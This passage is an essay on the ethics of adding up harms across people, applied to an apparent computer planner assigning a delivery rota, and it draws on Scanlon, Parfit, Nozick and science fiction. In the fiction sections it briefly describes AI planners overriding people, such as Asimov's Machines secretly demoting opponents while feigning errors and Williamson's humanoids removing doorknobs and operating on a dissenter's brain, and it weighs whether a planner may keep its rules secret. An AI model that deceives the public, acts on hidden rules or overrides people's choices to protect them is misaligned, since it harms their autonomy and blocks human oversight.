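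One way out is to deny a step, but then there must be some harm so bad that no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh it. Norcross doubts that anyone honestly thinks one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The other way out is to deny transitivity. In his example, the driver of a runaway trolley must choose among three tracks. One choice would cause a death, another a million broken legs, and the third ten billion headaches. Without transitivity, each choice can be better than one of the others and worse than the other, so whatever the driver does is wrong. A planner with such a ranking could keep switching to a better plan and end up with the one it started with, as could a planner that applied the Kaldor–Hicks test in both directions.

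The best-known version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality. In October 2007 he asked whether it would be worse for one person to endure fifty years of torture or for 3^^^3 people (a number far too large to write out) each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), he explains the contrary intuition as a failure to multiply. He cites research in which people would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than one, and the same amount to save 50,000 lives as 5,000. Such findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that dust specks could never add up to torture, but they don't show that adding up harms is correct.

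Yudkowsky also objects to always giving great harms priority over small ones. He repeats the computer scientist Peter Norvig's remark that if the First Law of Asimov's robots had strict priority, no robot would ever show any sign of obeying the other two laws, because some tiny risk to a human being would always determine what it did. For the same reason, a planner that gave absolute priority to preventing deaths would use all its resources on tiny reductions in risk and none on people's free time.

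In the blog post *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) restates the chain with hot water, claiming that it is worse for 100 people to boil in water at 199.99 degrees than for one person to boil at 200, and worse again for 10,000 people to boil at 199.98. A reader objected that a trillion radio waves can't knock loose an electron that one gamma ray can. The comparison has some force, because frequency is continuous and yet this effect has a sharp cutoff. But it doesn't show that the badness of pain has one too.

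The chain is of limited use to a planner because it requires so many people. If 110 degrees is mildly uncomfortable, the hot-water version takes 9,000 steps and ends with 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people in the water. A planner responsible for the whole world would run out of people at the fifth step, with the water still at 199.95 degrees. A smaller multiplier might work, but the argument doesn't specify one. At most it establishes that some number of small harms outweighs a great one, and a planner has to know whether the number it is weighing is large enough.

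The dust-speck case also reverses the planner's usual problem, because it weighs tiny harms to many people against a terrible harm to one. On the delivery rota, the one person stands to lose only ten hours. To accept the rota, you only have to agree that it would be worse for 99 people to lose an hour each than for one person to lose ten. That claim comes near the start of the chain, where the steps are easiest to believe. Someone who would never torture one person to prevent dust specks can therefore still run the rota.

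The chain is a bigger problem for people who accept some of its steps but not all. One such view, limited aggregation, adds up smaller claims only if they are close enough in size to the larger one. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, report that Norcross and Patrick Tomlin have accused this view of breaking principles of rational choice such as transitivity. Refusing to add at all is also difficult. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, observes that theories which justify an act only by what it means for single persons deal well with choices between a life and many headaches, but can't readily explain why it matters how many lives one saves.

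### A hundred rotas

Even the losers might accept Hicks's defence that people who lose by one change gain by others, and almost everyone comes out ahead in the end. The defence holds only if there are many changes of roughly similar size and the losses are spread among different people.

Someone who drives k times in a hundred delivery rotas loses ten hours each time they drive and gains one hour each time they don't, for a net gain of 100 − 11k hours. The table shows the probability of each result if the planner picks the driver at random each time.

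| Times drawn | Chance | Hours gained overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 100 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 89 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 78 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 67 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 56 or fewer |

Even someone drawn nine times finishes an hour ahead, and a tenth draw is vanishingly unlikely.

The draw doesn't have to be fair for a person to expect a gain. Their chance of driving only has to be below 1 in 11, so somebody nine times as likely to drive as the average person expects to come out slightly ahead. But a person who drives every second time finishes 450 hours behind, and one who drives every time loses 1,000 hours. By then the other 99 people have together gained 9,900 hours, so a planner that considers only the sum has no reason to stop.

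A hundred rotas also take time. After the first ten, nearly one person in ten has driven at least once and is behind. Someone who is dying or about to move away may never see the later gains. Hicks's argument covers all of a planner's policies together, so new buses might make up for a bad rota. But if the same poor district gets the lorries and the night shifts and is last to get new buses, its losses accumulate across policies, and no single department's figures will show the total.

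Losses too small to notice can also add up. Norcross discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with a thousand settings above zero and receives 10,000 dollars each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel any single increase, so he always accepts, yet at the top setting he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross replies that some of the increases must have made a real difference, since the man wasn't screaming at the start and is screaming at the end. A planner that ignored every loss too small for people to notice could similarly impose a serious loss on a driver, without compensating him.

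Hicks's defence therefore supports adding up gains and losses as a general policy, but it also requires a record of who has already lost, which the sum leaves out. It justifies each loss by what the loser gets in the long run. In that respect it is closer to the Pareto principle than to Bentham, who would have accepted the driver's 1,000 hours as long as the balance was positive.

### Giving some losses more weight

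A planner that adds up gains and losses can still protect people who are badly off. The simplest reason for it to do so is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra hour or pound tends to do less good the more a person already has. Suppose 99 people with 20 free hours each gain one hour, and a driver loses ten. The table shows the plan's score under two assumptions about how quickly the value of an extra hour falls as a person has more free time. Figures are comparable only within a row.

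| When free time doubles, an extra hour is worth | Gain to the 99 | Loss to a driver with 20 hours | Loss to a driver with 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as much | 4.83 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| a quarter as much | 0.236 | 0.050 | 0.417 |

Under the first assumption, the planner accepts the plan for both drivers. Under the second, it accepts the plan for the driver with 20 hours but rejects it for the one with 12, who would have only two left. The second assumption also favors spreading losses, because taking one hour from each of ten people with 20 hours does only about half as much damage as taking ten hours from one of them.

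Giving priority to the worse off differs from diminishing marginal utility, which concerns how much good an hour does, though the two can produce the same numbers. Priority is the moral claim that a given amount of good matters more when it goes to somebody whose life is going badly. If two drivers would suffer equally from losing an evening, a planner that gave priority to the worse off would still spare the one with the harder life. The formula adds up a transformed version of each person's well-being, such as its square root, so that each further unit counts for less. Sen and Weymark's objection matters in practice because a planner that takes its numbers from people's caution about gambles and then applies a priority weight may be weighting the same loss twice.

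Both kinds of weighting depend on how much a person has, so a driver who starts with plenty gets little protection however much the planner takes. As long as a driver keeps some free time, the gains to enough winners can still outweigh his loss. In the second row of the table, 99 winners are too few to justify taking ten hours from the driver who has 12, but 176 would be enough.

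## Moral philosophy: the case for limits on adding up

Some philosophers think that adding up gains and losses across people is the wrong calculation, whatever weights the planner uses. If the driver gave up ten hours this week to gain 99 later, he would be making a good trade because he would enjoy the gain himself, but on the delivery rota the gain goes to other people.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians overlook this difference. They take the way a sensible person balances losses and gains within one life and apply it to a whole society, as though a single spectator felt everybody's pleasures and pains. Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that society consists of individual people and isn't itself a person who can accept a loss now for a later gain. A planner that takes from one person to benefit the rest, he argued, simply uses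 that person. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

Utilitarians accept that people are separate, so the objection must explain what follows from that. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that it supports adding up. He thinks each person has independent value, so torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, and only a view that accepts this fully respects them as separate people. This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to count victims. It is less effective on the rota, where the dispute is about whether 99 small gains to different people can count as much as one large gain, even though nobody receives a large gain.

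### One complaint at a time

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed contractualism, a theory that compares individual complaints instead of totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In Scanlon's original version of 1998, people could object to a principle only on their own behalf, so they could not combine their complaints. The driver would lose ten hours under the rota, while nobody would lose more than one hour if it were dropped. His complaint is therefore the strongest, even if 99 million people would each lose an hour.

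Comparing complaints differs from maximin, which lets the planner take ten hours from a driver who has far more free time than everyone else. When complaints are compared, that driver still has the strongest one, unless being better off weakens it.

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example, in which electrical equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though waiting won't make the injury worse. To free him, rescuers must turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. Suppose his extra hour of pain is as bad as interrupting the match for ten million viewers. If a hundred million people are watching, a planner that adds up harms will leave him there until the match ends. Scanlon thought the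 rescuers should free him at once, however large the audience. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

Comparing complaints one at a time gives the right answer for Jones, but it goes wrong when the losses are nearly equal. The British philosopher Derek Parfit inspired an example in which one person will suffer agony for a hundred years unless a million others suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The first person's complaint is slightly stronger than anyone else's, so under this method the million must suffer. A planner using the same method would have to spare the driver ten hours even if that meant taking nine hours and 59 minutes from each of the other 99 people.

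Comparing individual complaints is also a problem when the losses are equal. Suppose the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Most people think the lifeguard should save the five. But all six have the same complaint, so the comparison ends in a tie, and tossing a coin looks like the only fair policy.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier ban on adding up a mistake. He says that moral principles must take account of everyone's reasons, and that comparing a complaint only with the strongest one on the other side leaves most of those reasons out. His new method lets equal reasons balance each other. Suppose a lifeguard can save either Ann, who is on one rock, or Ben and Cara, who are on another. Ann can't reasonably reject a rule to save Ben and Cara, because Ben's reason balances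 hers and Cara's is left over. But Ben can reasonably reject a rule that allows the lifeguard to save Ann, because Cara's reason balances Ann's and his own is left over. The number of people therefore matters, although being in a larger group doesn't make anyone's own reason stronger.

When the losses differ in size, the method needs an exchange rate between them. If 98 people's lost hours were enough to balance the driver's ten, the 99th person's hour would decide in favour of the rota. Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general way to set such rates.

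He also has a new explanation of the transmitter room. Small reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and relevance depends on more than their size. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, so it should count them when it schedules maintenance. But it doesn't owe them the match if that means leaving Jones in agony, so there is nothing to add up in that decision. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance and that deciding what is relevant is itself a moral judgement. This is a problem for planning by computer, because somebody has to specify which calculations should include the same 15 minutes and which should leave them out.

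### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is an attempt to turn relevance into a rule. The American philosopher Frances Kamm, who developed the idea in the 1990s, thought that even considering somebody else's lost finger would be disrespectful to a dying person. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, wanted to explain two common judgements. One is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before we save one from death. The other is that we should save one person from death before we spare any number of people a very minor harm.

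Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's rule in steps:

1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the planner can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
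5. The planner should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

The result depends on what counts as "strong enough" in the fourth step. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, suggests asking whether we could sympathise with a person who put their own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. It is hard to sympathise with someone who insists on keeping one minute when this takes ten hours from somebody else, but much easier if they would otherwise lose a whole evening.

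Suppose a gain is relevant if it is at least a twentieth of the driver's loss. The driver loses ten hours under each of these plans, so the threshold is 30 minutes.

| What others gain | Adding everything up | Limited aggregation | One complaint at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 people gain a minute each | accept, by one minute | reject | reject |
| 99 people gain an hour each | accept | accept | reject |
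| One person gains 11 hours | accept | accept | accept |
| One person's life is saved | accept | accept | accept |

The threshold of a twentieth is arbitrary. If it were a fifth, the delivery rota in the second row would fail. Voorhoeve's test doesn't settle which threshold is right, because people will differ in how much they sympathise with someone who keeps an hour. The three approaches disagree only in the first two rows, where each winner gains less than the driver loses.

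### Horton's dilemma

Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that every version of limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts in some cases, so we should always add up harms. Hart (2024) restates the problem in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, using an example about hospital wards. In this example, a lost limb is serious enough to count against a death, while a lost finger counts against paraplegia but not against a death. Four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia.

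| Choice | One side | Other side | Whom limited aggregation saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of wards | 1 person dying | 5 losing a limb | The five |
| Second pair of wards | 100 facing paraplegia | 1,000 losing a finger | The thousand |
| Wards merged | 1 dying and 100 facing paraplegia | 5 losing a limb and 1,000 losing a finger | The dying patient and the hundred |

The verdict in the last row looks less wrong than its opposite, even though it lets two losing wards win by merging. Suppose the planner must first choose between the dying patient and the thousand people losing a finger. The fingers don't count, so it saves the life. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia join the dying patient's ward, and five people about to lose a limb join the other. If the planner sets the five limbs against the death, they outweigh it, the fingers count again, and it abandons the dying patient.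 It does this even though more people joined his ward than the other, and with worse injuries.

Hart accepts the verdict in the table. He matches each claim with the closest one on the other side, so he sets the five limbs against the hundred cases of paraplegia, which easily outweigh them. That leaves nothing serious enough to set against the death. Merging the wards changes the result, but he thinks this is no stranger than a football team whose players combine well beating a team of better individuals.

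In another of Horton's examples, four buttons each save one of the groups. You may press one of the two on your left and one of the two on your right. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, limited aggregation requires you to save the five limbs and then the thousand fingers. If your arms are slightly longer, you may save the dying patient and the people facing paraplegia instead. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant, and that the choices make up one decision only if one restricts the other, for example if pressing the button for the limbs cuts the wire to the button for paraplegia.

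This deals with the buttons, but it causes a new problem for a planner that runs a whole economy. A van or an hour of a nurse's time that goes to one use can't go to another, so nearly all of the planner's choices restrict one another. By Hart's criterion they are close to being a single decision, and in an economy somebody is always dying. Unless other grave claims balance that death, nobody's free hour will count. A planner could avoid this by giving each department a fixed budget, but then its moral verdicts would depend on the boundaries between departments.

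Planners also usually have more than two options. *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* describes rescuers choosing among islands where one person faces death, 1,000 face losing an arm and 1,000,000 face losing a finger. If lost fingers can be weighed against lost arms, and lost arms against deaths, but lost fingers can't be weighed against deaths, then each group can have priority over one of the others and none comes first. Philosophers are still trying to fix the theory. The programme for *Partial Aggregation*, a September 2025 workshop at the University of Manchester, lists sessions on refining it and on whether to move beyond relevance altogether.

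Limited aggregation faces a different problem when decisions are repeated. Suppose 602 people run the plan in which one person loses ten hours and the other 601 each gain a minute. They run it 602 times, and each person takes one turn losing. Each person loses 600 minutes once and gains a minute 601 times, so everyone finishes a minute ahead. A planner that applies limited aggregation to each round separately will reject all 602 and leave everyone worse off.

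In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies to a related argument by Horton about risk and series of decisions. Wu blames the bad results on assumptions about how choices made at different times must fit together, and gives independent reasons to doubt those assumptions. A planner could also answer the argument more practically by judging the series as a whole. The planner would then have to keep to the rotation, because whoever loses ten hours in the first round needs nearly all the other rounds to get them back.

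Risk makes it harder to judge decisions one by one. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar starts from the belief that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Most people would still accept a tiny risk of one death to prevent enough headaches. But if the planner accepts that risk often enough, somebody will almost certainly die.

### When one person gains more than another loses

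If ten hours of driving delivers a medicine that saves someone's life, the dispute about adding up doesn't matter, because the patient's claim is far stronger than the driver's. Scanlon's own principle of rescue is that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice, so the driver should probably volunteer.

But a larger gain for somebody else isn't always enough. In one of Parfit's cases, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think Grey may keep it. Scanlon's explanation is that people have strong reasons to want security, which here means being able to count on keeping their organs. White wants security too. If people had to hand over an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, White would have to give it up as soon as a needier patient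 came along.

The same reasoning applies to free time. If the planner could take anyone's evening whenever someone else would benefit more from it, nobody could sign up for an evening class or promise to look after a grandchild. A rule that lets the planner do this only to save a life takes away much less security, and people get more in return, because any of them might need the medicine.

A further question is whether the driver may refuse. The philosopher Theron Pummer thinks individual comparisons can give a person permission to refuse a sacrifice, even though what we are required to do depends partly on how many people need help. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025) argues that reconciling these two ideas takes more work than he suggests. Even if the driver is wrong to refuse, it doesn't follow that the planner may force him.

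### Using people as a means

The complaint that a planner uses people goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A rough test of whether a plan uses someone is whether it would work equally well if the person it harms didn't exist. When a planner sends lorries down a street, the residents lose sleep, but the lorries would get through just as well if the houses were empty. Asimov's Machines, by contrast, could not protect themselves unless members of the Society for Humanity lost their influence.

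The traditional doctrine of double effect gives this difference great moral weight. It can permit an army to bomb a military target even though civilians nearby will die, but forbids it to kill the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. The doctrine doesn't fit every case. In an example by Judith Thomson, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track that loops back towards them. Only hitting a person on the loop stops the trolley before it reaches the five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would divert it, even though hitting that person is what saves the five.

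Scanlon rejects the doctrine. He thinks intentions don't themselves determine whether an act is permissible, but they do help us predict what someone will do next. That alone is a good reason to care about a planner's intentions. If residents fit double glazing, a planner that merely tolerates their lost sleep has no reason to interfere. If a member of the Society found another way to stay influential, a Machine would have to block that too. People can't protect themselves from a planner whose plan requires them to lose, because it will counter any success they have.

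The delivery driver's position is less serious because the plan requires his work but doesn't require him to lose anything by doing it. The plan works just as well if he enjoys the drive or if a volunteer takes over.

### Consent and payment

Most of the objection to using the driver disappears if he agrees to the shift. But if a planner needed everyone's agreement for everything, each person would have a veto. The philosopher Gerald Gaus accepts something close to such a veto. He thinks a rule is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks the poor don't deserve help could then block any duty to help them.

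Consent can also be worth very little, because a driver who depends on the planner for his flat and his next job may agree to things he hates. Scanlon cares more about whether people had a real opportunity to avoid a burden. Someone who knows the deadline for collecting theatre tickets and forgets it has nobody else to blame, although he never decided to miss the play. A planner can offer similar opportunities by announcing shifts early and letting drivers swap them, though this does little for a driver with no one to swap with.

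If the planner can't get consent, it might compensate people for the harm instead. Nozick asked why anyone should need permission to do something to another person, or in his terms to cross that person's boundary, if they pay full compensation afterwards. One of his several answers was that permitting this would cause fear. If people could break one another's arms and pay for it, everybody would worry about their arms, and those whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for the worry. Fear matters much less for minor harms, such as losing an evening, because few people are terrified of them.

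Nozick's second answer, about who gets the gains, does apply to the driver. Suppose ten hours are worth 60 pounds to him and the rota is worth 600 pounds to everyone else. Full compensation of 60 pounds leaves him only as well off as before, while the others keep 540. If they had needed his permission, he could have bargained for a share of that. Treating him well would therefore require the planner to pay him more than his loss.

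Nozick allowed some boundary crossings with compensation, for instance when finding and negotiating with everyone affected would be too expensive. He would not have accepted a planner that assigns work, since he thought even a tax on earnings was on a par with forced labour.

Peter Railton argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that a strict right against boundary crossings forbids even trivial pollution, because smoke from one chimney puts particles in the lungs of thousands of people who never agreed to it. The owner can't ask them all for permission, and sending each a fraction of a penny would cost more than the harm is worth. Nozick proposed that society should permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, and that those who benefit should compensate the people who suffer most of the pollution. That seems sensible, but it requires adding up benefits and costs across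 people. Anyone who defends strict rights against a planner also needs a way to decide which harms are too small to violate them.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who loses

People may be unable to accept a loss once they know it will fall on them, but still have good reason to agree in advance to a policy that might harm them. Ex ante contractualists therefore compare people's complaints about their prospects under a policy, rather than their complaints about its results. Johann Frick defended this view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), and according to the Stanford entry, most contractualists, including Scanlon, now either accept it or combine it with judging policies by their results.

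The main attraction of judging complaints by people's prospects is that it permits ordinary risks. Suppose that Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life, dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. If we judge by results, he has a stronger complaint against driving than anyone has against a ban, and a similar complaint will arise against every useful activity that eventually kills somebody. But given his prospects beforehand, the tiny risk was worth taking. This reasoning applies only to people who share in the benefits. An Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path gains nothing from air travel, so he can object to the risk of falling debris even before any falls.

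The view is harder to defend when the planner can identify the victims. Kamm compares two policies for ambulances. The first lets them speed to hospital when this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. The second forbids an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Both policies save more people than they kill, and agreeing to either might improve every resident's chance of survival. Many people accept the first and reject the second, because under the second the driver can see the person he is about to kill.

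Frick answers cases of this kind by requiring each stage of a policy to be justifiable to everyone affected, given what people know when they carry out that stage. A lottery that picked children for lethal medical experiments might improve every child's prospects if it led to enough cures. It would still fail Frick's test, because at the last stage somebody would have to force an identified child into the laboratory.

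The lottery for the delivery rota also has two stages. Before the draw, everybody has good prospects. Afterwards, the planner has to make one identified person lose ten hours so that others can gain one each, and this person can complain just as he could without a lottery. One reply is that his prospects were good only because losers couldn't back out. Scanlon reasons similarly that promises would give nobody any assurance if people could break them whenever a third party stood to gain more. The reply is reasonable when someone has lost ten hours in a fair draw, but few people would give it to the child.

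Looking only at each person's prospects can also protect the wrong person. In an example by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred workers are in a field that contains an unexploded mine. If Z disarms it, Z will certainly get pneumonia. If Z doesn't, one of the workers will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a 1 per cent chance of that injury, which is equivalent to a tenth of a case of pneumonia. On this view, Z therefore has the strongest complaint and may leave the mine alone, even though everyone knows that one of the workers will then suffer the worse harm.

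Better forecasts make the difficulty worse for a planner. A computer with a good deal of data about the hundred workers might predict which of them would step on the mine. That worker's complaint would then be ten times as strong as Z's, although the facts about the mine would be the same. On the delivery rota, a planner that can predict who will lose can't justify the loss by pointing to everyone's equal chances, unless it actually draws lots.

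### Small harms that add up

Each of these views can permit minor harms that build up into a serious one. Scanlon considers a person who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. A duty to rescue a drowning child is easy to accept if it arises once in a lifetime, but she might face it again and again. Whether or not she must keep rescuing children, the burden gives her a reason to demand a fence or a lifeguard. The driver who lives nearest the depot can make a similar demand, so the planner should be looking for another driver even if each shift is justified.

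Small harms can also come from many sources. Parfit mentions acts of pollution that each shorten other people's lives by less than a minute. If half a million acts each shortened everybody's life by one minute, everybody would lose nearly a year. Scanlon thinks that such an act is usually wrong because it breaks a social norm that people need for their protection. If no such norm exists, he adds, people should help to establish one, not just quietly refrain from polluting.

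Parfit gives an extreme version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the electric current through each of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. Each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would have noticed the difference if he had stayed at home. Parfit still thought that they all act wrongly, because together they inflict severe pain.

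In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan denies that every press could be imperceptible. As Norcross did with the self-torturer, he argues that some increase must make a difference, because at some point one more press will change what a victim reports. No torturer knows whether his press will be the one, so each risks causing real harm. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that this doesn't follow. The line between feeling no pain and feeling some may be vague, like the line between being bald and having hair, where no single hair makes the difference. Even if there is a sharp threshold, someone may have good evidence that his own act is far from it.

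The disagreement matters much less for a planner that presses all thousand buttons than for individuals who control only their own. The planner causes all of the pain whichever side is right, so it can't be excused on the grounds that the effect of each press was too small to feel. That excuse could return if the planner left buses, rotas and housing to separate programs, since each could overlook the total harm, just as separate departments can.

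### Secret rules

People can't object to an accumulating loss if they don't know about it. Some utilitarians have nevertheless defended secrecy. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, if openness would set a bad example or cause alarm. He saw that this opinion would do harm if widely known, and concluded that it too should remain comparatively secret.

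Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. It suits a society in which an enlightened elite calculates what is best while everyone else follows simpler rules. Rawls ruled it out with his publicity condition, which requires principles of justice that everyone could know and accept as the basis of their society.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if the consequences of an act determine whether it is right, and publicity changes the consequences, then secrecy can make the difference between a right act and a wrong one. The argument is valid, but acting on it requires someone to judge correctly that an act will stay secret and that people are better off not knowing, and the secrecy prevents others from checking that judgement. A computer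 planner might keep secrets better than a colonial governor, so it could more safely assume that an act will stay secret, but a mistake about whether people are better off not knowing would be harder to correct.

Secrecy can sometimes reduce harm. Suppose a city has to remove hazardous waste. If officials warn residents to stay indoors, 12 curious people will climb the barriers and damage their lungs. If officials remove the waste at night without telling anyone, eight people nearby will suffer the same damage. A planner that only counts injuries will choose secrecy. Contractualists prefer the warning, because the 12 had a chance to protect themselves and the eight did not. The Stanford entry adds that people have reason to object when officials hide information because they think the public can't handle it.

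Scanlon's point about security is another reason to publish the limits on what a planner may do. A secret limit might keep the driver from losing more than ten hours, but he couldn't rely on it when making plans, and he wouldn't know if the planner had broken it.

Publicity does not require a planner to publish every detail. If a planner published a rule allowing surprise factory inspections but kept the dates secret, the inspections would still work. The Machines could not have published a rule that they demote their opponents while pretending to make mistakes, because the rule would have stopped working once the opponents read it.

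## Fiction and philosophy on planners that do not feel

A planner might publish its limits and keep to them, yet feel nothing for the driver who loses ten hours. Whether this matters depends on what a human official's feelings contribute to the same decision. Sympathy might make the official both understand how bad the loss is and care about it. Reluctance might stop the official from taking too much. Regret might be a way of acknowledging that the driver gave something up for other people. A computer may be able to do only some of these four jobs by other means.

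Fiction has imagined planners with very different feelings. Evgenii Zamiatin's *We* (1924) describes a state that has turned ethics into arithmetic. Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids* (1996) includes "With Folded Hands", a 1947 story about robots that protect people from everything. In Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer appears to run the world. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), a computer predicts crimes. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012) are set in a rich society run by artificial "Minds" that are fond of people.

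| Work | Who plans | What the planner feels | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We* | The Well-Doer, a man who rules ten million people | Disdain for pity | Privacy, choice of partner, sometimes their lives |
| "With Folded Hands" | Robots with a single central brain | Nothing | Work, danger and anything else worth doing |
| *This Perfect Day* | UniComp, a computer, and the man who secretly controls it | The computer feels nothing; the man enjoys power | Strong emotions, choice and old age |
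| "All the Troubles of the World" | Multivac, a computer | Misery | A father loses his freedom and his son nearly commits a crime |
| The Culture novels | The Minds | Affection, amusement, guilt | Little at home, but a great deal when the Minds meddle abroad |

### Finding out how bad a loss is

Underhill, the main character of "With Folded Hands", sells an older kind of robot until the new ones, the humanoids, bankrupt him. They rebuild his house with doors that only they can open. When he asks for doorknobs so he can get into the bathroom by himself, one of them answers that people no longer need to open doors. It understands the request, but its Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and the humanoids don't count the lack of a doorknob as harm.

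The missing doorknob is a minor loss by itself, and Williamson adds many more. The humanoids plan to take over all driving. On planets where their service is complete, they forbid science and most active sports, ration alcohol and watch people on their walks in the park. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, finds people sitting idle because the robots do everything better, and he considers this worse than war or poverty.

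The humanoids' lack of feeling is probably not the main problem, though a planner that felt something for Underhill might have let him keep his doorknobs. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) compares the humanoids with Asimov's robots and finds that both follow nearly the same basic rules. The humanoids stop a woman from cooking because kitchens contain sharp tools, and from reading novels because the characters are unhappy. Susan Calvin's Machines seem to feel no more than the humanoids do, but they don't interfere with anyone's cooking. The difference must lie in what each kind of machine counts as harm and how much risk it accepts.

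Love can also make people overprotective. Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the story's emotional force came from his first three years, which he spent on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother was so afraid for him that she kept him in a crib too long, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

An article in The Conversation about robots that look after old people suggests a rule that would have helped him as a boy. Robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's choice if it leads only to minor injury. Someone over 65, for example, can reasonably prefer the after-effects of a fall to constant monitoring. A robot can follow this rule without feeling anything, but fear may make it harder for a relative to follow.

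Sympathy helps Sledge notice something the humanoids miss. He lives for years beside their central brain, sure that most people are grateful, until a man crosses mountains and burning lava to shoot him. The hatred in the man's eyes makes Sledge wonder what he has done wrong. The humanoids have better evidence, because they have already blocked other attempts on his life and treated many unhappy people. But they see the hatred as a defect in the man, so they operate on his brain. He wakes with a silly grin and whispers that he likes them. Sledge's feelings had earlier hidden the problem from him, because war had destroyed his faith in people and, as he admits, he fell in love with his machines.

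*A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, says that when we see signs of somebody's feeling, such as the look on their face, we form an idea of the feeling that becomes so lively that we begin to share it. Hume called this process sympathy and thought that our moral judgements come from it, so a creature without sympathy wouldn't see cruelty as wrong. He knew that we sympathise more with people close to us, and he wanted us to correct for this, much as we allow for distance when we judge the size of a building.

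The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that we correct for it well enough. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares empathy, by which he means feeling what we think others feel, to a spotlight that lights up a few people and leaves the rest in the dark. He describes an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment to ease her pain. People who had tried to imagine how Sheri felt were more willing to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more. An official who spends the evening with the delivery driver may similarly feel all of his ten hours and none of the 99 hours that other people would gain.

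Bloom's examples show that sympathy measures losses badly, but we may still need it to detect some of them. Carissa Véliz makes a similar claim in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She compares algorithms to imaginary creatures that behave like moral people but have no inner experience. She argues that we learn what pain and pleasure mean by feeling them, so an algorithm can't understand what it does to people when it hurts them.

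One could reply that people often judge pains they have never had. A male obstetrician learns about labour pains from what his patients tell him, and he can be good at deciding who needs relief first. A planner drawing up the rota has to know roughly how large the driver's loss is compared with other people's gains. It doesn't have to know what the loss feels like, unless that is the only way to judge its size.

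Joseph Weizenbaum, the American computer scientist who wrote one of the first conversation programs, thought that knowledge often comes only from experience. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. His colleague John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum answered that they know a great deal from having lived as human beings and could never put all of it into words. This is a good argument for letting a former night driver review the rota, but a weaker one for human officials in general, because a computer with survey answers from a thousand drivers may hold more information about the driver's life than a judge who has never worked nights.

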